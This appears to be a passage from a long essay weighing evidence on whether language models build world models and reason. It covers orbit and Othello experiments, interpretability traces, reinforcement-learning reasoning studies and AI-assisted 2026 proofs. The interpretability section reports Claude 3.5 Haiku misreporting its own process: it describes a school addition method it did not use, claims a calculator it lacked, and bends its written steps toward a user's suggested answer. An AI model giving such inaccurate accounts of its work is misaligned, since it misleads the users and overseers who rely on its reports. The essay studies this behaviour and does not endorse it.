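The original random-walk network didn't need to be larger. It had 1.5 billion weights and saw 4.7 billion tokens once, about three tokens per weight, far below the 20 that Hoffmann's team recommended for text. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller network lost its place a third as often, though its training also differed. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same routes six times. Their ordinary network completed 85 percent of trips when random detours replaced 75 percent of its turns, compared with 74 percent in the original study. Training the network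 to also predict its own next internal state raised this to 95 percent, as did training it to predict several turns ahead.

### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 1600s. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also makes apples fall and causes the tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them. This is the most direct experiment on whether prediction leads to the kind of explanation Deutsch and Chomsky care about.

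1. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws, and recorded the positions every week or every six months.
2. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. It accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in them.
3. They then trained the same network briefly on a new task, which was to give the force on a planet at each moment. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points. A network that already worked with Newton's quantities should need few examples.
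4. They compared its answers with the true forces at the remaining points. The answers were poor.
5. They repeated the exercise for the strength of the force on 10,000 simulated systems, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers.
6. As a check, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities and ran the same search on its answers.

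Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The check in step 6 recovered this law in all five samples of solar systems. The network's answers gave a different formula for each sample, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. Ilya Sutskever's claim that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality is therefore false as a general rule.

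The test of the full formula was somewhat unfair. Doubling a planet's mass would double the force on it but also make it twice as hard to move, so its path around a heavy sun would stay the same. Its mass therefore can't be worked out from positions alone, yet the method in step 6 was given the masses directly. Vafa's team partly allowed for this by supplying two true forces for each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed too. The solar-system result is stronger evidence, because the force points towards the sun whatever the masses are, and the network often got that direction wrong.

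Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 took a smaller test, with 450 positions and ten force values for each of five solar systems. Most of their predictions were poor, but they were not told that the values were forces, and all three models are now old.

### Recovering the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. At the start of training, the network represents bin 3,500 as no closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, so it has to learn which bins are near each other. Vafa's network had learned this only roughly, and a network can't compute a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

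Liu's team supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The new network predicted orbits well, but it did so as Kepler did, from the shape of the ellipse. Probes could read the ellipse's dimensions from the network almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers gave a network only the last two positions, the result reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

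Two positions are enough because Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1, and a network receives its position every 0.2 units of time. The planet was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would go straight on to (1.02, 0.20). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, so it arrives at (0.98, 0.20). To predict this position from only the previous two, the network has to compute the pull, or something equivalent to it.

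People who already knew Newton's laws chose the limit of two positions. All the simulated suns also had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (Liu, 2026) adds that such a strict limit would harm other tasks, such as generating video that has to stay consistent over time.

Other changes have helped less, or have recovered a regularity in the orbits rather than the force. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the tokens but used positions relative to the star, and trained the network to predict how its internal state for each planet changes over time. In a single training run, agreement with the true direction of the force rose from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a different kind of network recovered Kepler's rule linking an orbit's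 size to its period.

Greater scale would have solved at most part of the problem. In a simpler one-dimensional world, Liu and his co-authors found that ten times as much data cut the error in the network's map of positions about 14-fold, although the gains slowed at large amounts of data. Using more than about eight numbers to represent each position internally hardly helped. More data might have corrected the map, but it probably wouldn't have led the network to use Newton's laws instead of Kepler's ellipses, because the networks that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions.

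The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so ellipses described their orbits exactly. Newton's theory predicts orbits better than Kepler's where ellipses fail, as when one planet disturbs another. A harder simulation, with several large planets and passing comets, would favor networks that learned the force law, so it would be a fairer test of whether scaling leads networks to learn it.

### Languages that no human could learn

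Researchers have also tested Chomsky's claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. An impossible language has rules of a kind that no human language uses, such as rules that depend on counting words. English attaches the "s" in "walks" directly to the verb. An impossible version might put it four words later, as in "She walk to the old station s".

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on English and on altered versions of it, including some with counting rules and some with shuffled words. The networks reached a lower loss in fewer steps on English than on the altered versions. This contradicts the claim that such networks learn everything equally well.

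Later work has weakened the result. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that networks learned several impossible languages easily, and that the hard ones were more complex or random. Any learner finds randomly shuffled words hard to predict. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the experiments don't test the contrast crucial to Chomsky's theory, between rules based on counting and rules based on phrases, because a network doesn't need to recognise phrases to learn an ending placed directly after the verb. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) bases its negative conclusion on existing multilingual models.

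The evidence about people is also thin. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes an early experiment with Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages. Researchers introduced him to Berber and to Epun, an invented language with rules thought to be impossible in a human language. He learned Berber readily but never mastered some of Epun's rules.

Networks clearly learn some patterns more readily than others, but nobody has shown that these biases match those of human learners. This matters more for linguistics than for superintelligence, because a model can use language without being a theory of it.

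### Why some networks find the rule

Networks are trained to predict well, so they tend to find the true rule when that is the easiest way to predict their data. Random taxi routes reach every part of the map and include driving mistakes that shortest routes mostly leave out. The choice of training data also mattered in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed when Vafa's team replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, but a network trained on artificial games did almost as well as before. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules.

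A network may also learn only as much of the world as its task requires. In the 2025 study, Vafa's team adapted Othello networks to reconstruct the board. One type often got discs wrong, but its incorrect boards tended to allow the same legal moves as the true ones. Even so, learning to predict moves helped the networks with other tasks. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves identified which colour had more discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one trained from scratch.

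A network's design and training affect which solution it learns most easily. Shrinking the weights favoured the clock method over memorised sums, and treating positions as unrelated tokens made distances hard to learn. Ordinary training is sometimes enough for a network to find the rules. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer that was trained on oscillating systems and computed the matrix exponential, the tool a physicist would use.

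### From small networks to frontier models

These experiments show what training to predict can produce, but not how often it does so in a frontier model. Frontier models train on far more varied data, which makes narrow shortcuts less useful but doesn't remove them all. In 2024 Vafa's team gave language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the score is weak evidence about current models.

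Frontier models can also write out intermediate steps and run programs. The orbit network had to produce each force in a single pass, whereas a current model could write a program to fit a formula to the data. The failures are therefore evidence mainly against the narrow version of the scaling claim, which says that pretraining alone is enough to produce superintelligence.

A frontier model has also been trained on thousands of textbooks that contain Newton's law, so it doesn't need to discover the law from orbits. The small networks are a better guide to problems whose answers nobody has written down, which a superintelligence would have to solve. Even if a network learned an unknown law, the law would still have to be identified and stated. Liu and his co-authors acknowledge that they could find the force with probes because they already knew what to look for, and that their network never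 outputs a law.

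## Whether language models reason or react: evidence from inside them

The researchers who found a representation of the board inside the Othello network knew to look for one. But nobody knows in advance what a commercial language model computes to reach an answer. The output alone can't show this, because an answer the model worked out can look exactly like one it recalled whole. Researchers therefore need methods that can reveal steps they didn't know to look for.

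### How to trace an answer

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They avoided this problem by training a second, more readable network to imitate the model's layers of neurons. This network has 30 million units, called features. Only a few are active at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas.

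For a single prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final output. They then drop the weak links, leaving a diagram of how the imitation reached its answer. This is only a hypothesis about the real model, so they test it by suppressing or boosting the matching activity there and checking whether the output changes as expected from the diagram.

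A trace leaves out a lot. The imitation misses part of the model's activity, and nobody can interpret that part. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one earlier word instead of another. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases that worked. Their traces are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist in the model, but not that those mechanisms are typical.

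### Steps and plans within a single pass

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A trace of the model's internal activity showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The trace also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut was working alongside the two-step inference.

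The model also planned ahead when it wrote verse. Although it produces one token at a time, it can evidently choose the last word of a line first and write towards it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for a word they had chosen, and the next line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method missed some plans.

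Some features work across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in all three languages. It also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that scale brings more abstract representations, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

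Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a language model's path from token to token contains nothing that corresponds to concepts, only regions where text of a certain kind is common. That claim is hard to reconcile with these experiments, in which researchers changed an internal state that stands for California or for "synonym" and the output changed as it would if the model used those concepts.

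### Right answers and wrong accounts of them

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. A trace of its computation showed two paths working at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other found the last digit using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

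The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The trace of that conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add by adopting whatever reduced its errors, but learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the method they were taught at school.

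So a system can compute an answer correctly and misreport how it did so. People also misreport their reasons, as the shoppers did when they credited the quality of identical stockings. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In many of the other cases, they explained why they preferred the face they had just turned down, sometimes by citing details that only that face had. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people often answer such questions from general ideas about what would be a plausible reason, much as the model did when it said it had carried the 1.

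A false account of a method doesn't show that the method was stupid, whether the account comes from a person or a model. But a good explanation from a model isn't evidence that the model used it, so critics are right to discount a model's descriptions of its own thinking.

The feature for the memorised fact about 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year in an academic citation. The citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

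In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found an even more piecemeal method in four older models. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely. For 226 − 68, one neuron favours results between 150 and 180. If a second neuron favoured results between 140 and 160, and a third favoured results ending in 8, only 158, the right answer, would get support from all three.

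About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce most of the arithmetic, and 91 percent of these followed a rule the team could name. When the team switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell from 95 percent to about 66 percent. It didn't fall to zero because other rules still supported the right answer. Just as many rules applied to the sums a model got wrong as to those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was weaker.

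This is good evidence that the models react by instinct, since a child who knows the column method can add numbers of any length. But the models had to answer immediately, and they read each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which hides the digits that the column method needs. The small network that learned to add on a clock found an exact method, so training can produce more than heuristics.

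### How training lengthened written reasoning

A model that writes out its work doesn't have to find an answer in one pass. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how a model could learn to do this well without people giving it examples of reasoning to copy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover this work, explains that DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with rewards only for reaching a correct final answer and for using the required layout.

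R1-Zero wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt got a score:

score = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts then score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes every token in a positively scored attempt more probable and every token in a negatively scored one less probable.

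R1-Zero's training did not directly reward long answers or rechecking. But an attempt that includes finding a mistake and starting again is more likely to end correctly, so such attempts became more common. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it often wrote "Wait" and went back over an earlier step. Its score on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to over 70 percent.

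R1-Zero's reward did not depend on its reasoning steps, so nothing kept them readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the steps were hard to follow and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained R1, the version meant for general use, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.

### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

A base model sometimes writes a correct solution before any reinforcement learning, so the training might teach it to reason or might only make it do more often what it could already do. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

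Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Reinforcement learning raises the chance to 80 percent on problem A but lowers it to zero on problem B.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning can be eight times better than its base model on a single attempt, yet solve fewer problems when both have many attempts. The pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when both had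 128 attempts at each problem. Base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. Training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one did widen the range of problems it could solve.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer only if another model judged its reasoning to be correct too. By that standard, the trained model did better than the base model at every number of attempts up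 to 1,024. However, guessing can't explain all of Yue's results. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 hard but elementary problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

A stronger reply is to find something the base model can't do at all. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it before. A model with 4 billion weights failed all 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because when every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and no attempt scores above the average. Sun's team began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only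 complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family.

In another set of tasks, Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models did well on new combinations of familiar difficulties but poorly when a problem required a different kind of insight, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat.

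Other controlled experiments help explain why results differ. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both ways. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models taught only one method levelled off at 50 to 60 percent, while those taught both reached at least 95 percent because they learned which method suited which problem. No model developed a third method.

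Models can combine skills they already have, though. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model that had learned the component skills separately learned new combinations through reinforcement learning, and its base version didn't catch up even with 512 attempts. When a model had only memorised finished combinations, its base version could match any gains with 32 attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 9 = 24. Their trained models handled more numbers than they had practised with, and expressions with unfamiliar structures.

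Recent work mostly supports Yue for ordinary training. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the versions they started from, which had already learned to reason in writing. When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing within it. When it was generous, the trained models made fewer errors. Problems that the starting model always got wrong added at most 2.1 percentage points. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model had solved only after training. Given up to 64 attempts, the base model solved all of them. The paper also found that a short training run mostly taught the required answer format, while 2,000 further steps modestly improved reasoning. The result may differ for models that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026)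 found that training widened the range of problems that a model with a search tool could solve when each search depended on the last, but not the range of pure mathematics problems.

All of these models are small, with at most 32 billion weights, and their training used far less computing power than a leading developer would use. The results show only the effects of short training runs, and nobody has published a comparable test of a frontier model.

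The distinction between ability and reliability also breaks down on long tasks, because a model that makes too many errors per step will never finish. Training that makes each step more reliable can let a model complete tasks that were practically out of reach, even if it teaches no new step. A high pass@k is also useful only if somebody can pick out the correct attempt, which is often the hard part. Scaling this kind of training could therefore greatly extend what models can do, but it would stall at problems that need an idea the model never produces, unless developers can reward partial progress towards it.

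### Whether the written steps do the work

Reinforcement learning could make a model write more without making it rely on what it writes. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes into it. The final answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Larger models tended to depend less on their reasoning, probably because they could answer more of the questions without it. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots removed its benefit, so extra tokens alone didn't help.

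Traces from inside Claude 3.5 Haiku show the same mixture. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, it worked out the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. It couldn't calculate the cosine of 23,423, but it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. In a third case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's answer, the model's steps changed to lead to the new one.

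In another trace, the model had to join the first letters of several words. It produced each letter by a separate path, and no feature represented the whole word. Later passes could read the word only after the model had written it, so the written text served as a working memory for something the model hadn't put together internally.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which token choices matter. They had a base model with 4 billion weights write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained version's token wherever the two models' choices of next token differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. Accuracy rose from 10 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3, and the answers became nearly twice as long. The base model wrote all the other tokens, so what it wrote clearly depended on those few substitutions.

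The details give both sides some support. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" produced 35 percent of the gain, although the word contains no reasoning, presumably because it led the model into the careful style of text that usually follows it. But inserting "Wait" according to fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices, so words that sound like checking are not enough by themselves. Where they appear and what follows them also matter.

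### How well the charge of instinct holds up

The critics are largely right about answers given in a single pass. Models add using rules of thumb and memorised facts, they can't report how they did it, and theorists have proved that a fixed number of layers limits how many steps they can take. Even so, "instinct" understates what a model does when, in a single pass, it infers Texas from Dallas or picks a rhyme before writing the line.

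The psychiatrist and philosopher Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, makes a broader objection. Chomsky long argued that human speech can't be a set of responses to stimuli, because people say things that are new and fit the situation but aren't dictated by it. Sripada replies that language models now do this too, so a mechanism for it exists and researchers can examine its parts. "Merely reacting" is a poor description of a system that passes a test Chomsky used to set human language apart, though this doesn't show that the human mechanism is similar.

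The charge that language models react rather than reason fails more clearly against a model that writes out steps, checks them and revises them. Each pass may still be a quick learned response, but experiments that alter the written steps show that the answer often depends on them. In some cases, especially on easy questions, the steps may not affect the answer, so their presence doesn't establish that the model reasoned in a given case.

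Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that truth is not a goal of text generation. This is roughly right about pretraining, which rewards whatever people tend to write. But reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards correct ones, and R1-Zero learned to look for its own mistakes because finding them increased its reward. Where answers cannot be checked automatically, developers have no equally direct way to train that habit, so the objection still largely applies.

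## Discoveries made with AI as a test of explanation

Answers are easiest to check in mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems settled some of its most famous open problems. This refutes the critics who said such systems could never find anything new. Deutsch and Chomsky made a narrower criticism, that networks have no explanations of their own. A proof doesn't automatically answer that criticism, because it can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. The 2026 results range from a disproof that mathematicians could rewrite in a few pages to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can yet explain from beginning to end.

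### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A fine square grid produces many such pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, a point has 12 others at distance 1, with four along its own row and column and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². If the spacing is 1/65, it has 36. But a finer grid needs many more points to fill the same area, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

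An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). A grid point is in effect a number a + bi, and the proof replaces such numbers with an endless series of richer number systems. Each system forms a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, which the proof then flattens onto the plane. If f measures the size of the system, then roughly

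number of points ≤ Bᶠ and number of unit distances ≥ Aᶠ, with A > B

A and B stay the same as f grows, so the number of unit distances is at least n to the power log A / log B. Any fixed power above 1 refutes Erdős's conjecture. If A were 11 and B were 10, the power would be 1.04. In the explicit example Alon and colleagues work out, the power is 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the grid-beating factor reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

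The model wrote the proof in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent to improve the presentation. Most of the ingredients came from earlier human work. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build suitable number systems, and others had used them to design codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number systems grow without limit in this problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thinks that no human should get credit for the solution.

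This proof explains why the grid was never the best arrangement. A single number system supplies only a limited range of directions in which points can be one unit apart, while a growing series of them supplies exponentially many. The guess behind this appears in the model's written reasoning, where it noted that the best arrangements might involve algebraic numbers of enormous degree, which could be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Perhaps most experts had believed Erdős. Human readers then found that the argument was more complicated than necessary. Will Sawin noticed that the model had used several prime numbers where one would do.

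*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes another system, a team of agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that has since reached the same central approach in 15 rounds without internet access. The system's developers chose the problem already knowing that the conjecture was false and that a model could disprove it.

### A counterexample that takes moments to check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps built from polynomials. The map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) changes areas by the same factor everywhere (the factor is 1), and another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture was that a polynomial map can always be undone in this way if its factor, the Jacobian determinant, is constant and not zero. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The announcement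 was a tiny social media post: "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx". (Melissa Lee put the post in the title of an article for The Conversation, which *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites.)

A counterexample has to send two different points to the same place, so checking one takes little more than computing one determinant and evaluating the polynomials at two points. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called this one extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The check shows that the conjecture is false, but not why these polynomials work or how anyone would think of them. Answering those questions is a large part of what Tao calls digestion, and he had begun it before the end of July.

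### Matrices and fluids

Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ operations. Since 1969 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many expected it to eventually reach 2. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4. In November it published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For n = 10,000, the new method takes about a billion operations instead of a trillion, ignoring a constant factor that could be large.

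Outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, which is good evidence that people can follow it. The proof of the limit is only days old. Lean has checked the exponent, so 9/4 is certainly right, but the check doesn't explain why the answer is 9/4 when so many experts expected 2.

OpenAI's 166-page September proof shows that under the Navier–Stokes equations, an outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity in a finite time. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, repeats a report that the work took as many as 10,000 agents. OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, assuming 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times that for a page of research. The estimate is very rough, but even if it is ten times too high, checking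 now takes far less time than reading.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any number x. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018, and the formula is only about 38,000 too high. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes. It says that all the function's non-trivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. This implies that the estimate is never far out:

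error < √x × ln x / (8π), for any x of at least 2,657

For a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million.

In October OpenAI released a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that the real parts of the zeros all lie below some fixed number less than 1. The error then grows roughly like a fixed power of x, with an exponent below 1 but possibly above 1/2. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that specialists have worked through the proof. It connects old concepts in ways nobody had noticed, although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new ones.

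The proof of the full hypothesis is much harder to understand. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found it with Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code (*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier, 2026).

According to the note, the argument descends from Stepanov's method, which was used to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis for curves. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeated ones, so if every point in a set is a zero repeated ten times, the set has at most 100 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a growing chain of "theta lifts", a known technique for carrying functions from one group of symmetries to another.

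If that account is right, Claude found a deep analogy, but specialists couldn't follow it. One told Quanta Magazine that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. According to Quanta, this result, unlike other recent ones, needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

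Checking a proof of this importance normally takes months, but the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" the next day, in a statement quoted in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). As Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the checks confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks, recorded in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and an independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 statements and definitions that the main theorems depend on.

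*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### How much of the difficulty is length?

Some of the obscurity was avoidable. Alpöge first said that he had held back a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore, he later called that figure a joke, said the real number was 60,000 and guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter Lean versions they had written with Claude. The table compares them with two Lean versions of the unit distance proof, described in *Beyond the Library* (2026).

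| Lean proof | Lines |
|---|---|
| Unit distance, *Beyond the Library* | 14,831 |
| Unit distance, Aleph Prover | About 33,000 |
| Riemann, compact rewrite | About 76,000 |
| Riemann, readable rewrite | About 300,000 |
| Riemann, original | About 17 million |

The comparison is crude because both unit distance versions use two older theorems without proving them. Still, the compact Riemann proof is only about five times as long as the shorter unit distance version.

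A shorter file is easier to study, but it isn't yet an explanation. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright. Others have produced an interactive map linked to the code and a 73-page account that identifies the steps it assumes without proof. McBurnett adds that within ten days the company Axiom extended the method to families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems.

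These efforts give some reason to expect that mathematicians will extract the ideas. Alpöge expects the argument to become massively simpler. Specialists did extract the ideas from the quasi-Riemann proof, but that proof combined ideas they already knew well, including some of their own.

### What a proof is for

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. In their view, a proof is special because it gives a mathematician a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, anyone with the right training can follow it and see that it holds. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted 17 million lines is relying on a report, even if an extremely reliable one.

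De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that the usual account of why ordinary proofs are trustworthy favours Lean. Published proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and people trust them because they assume somebody could in principle write out every step. A Lean file already contains every step. The argument that people can check ordinary proofs for themselves is also weaker in practice than in principle. Klainerman mentions that his group's proof about the stability of black holes fills well over two thousand pages, which few people will ever go through.

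Being readable doesn't make an argument correct either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett recounts that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, as well as one crucial step that was equivalent to the hypothesis. Masullo's manuscript was more like a traditional proof than Alpöge's files, but only the files established the theorem.

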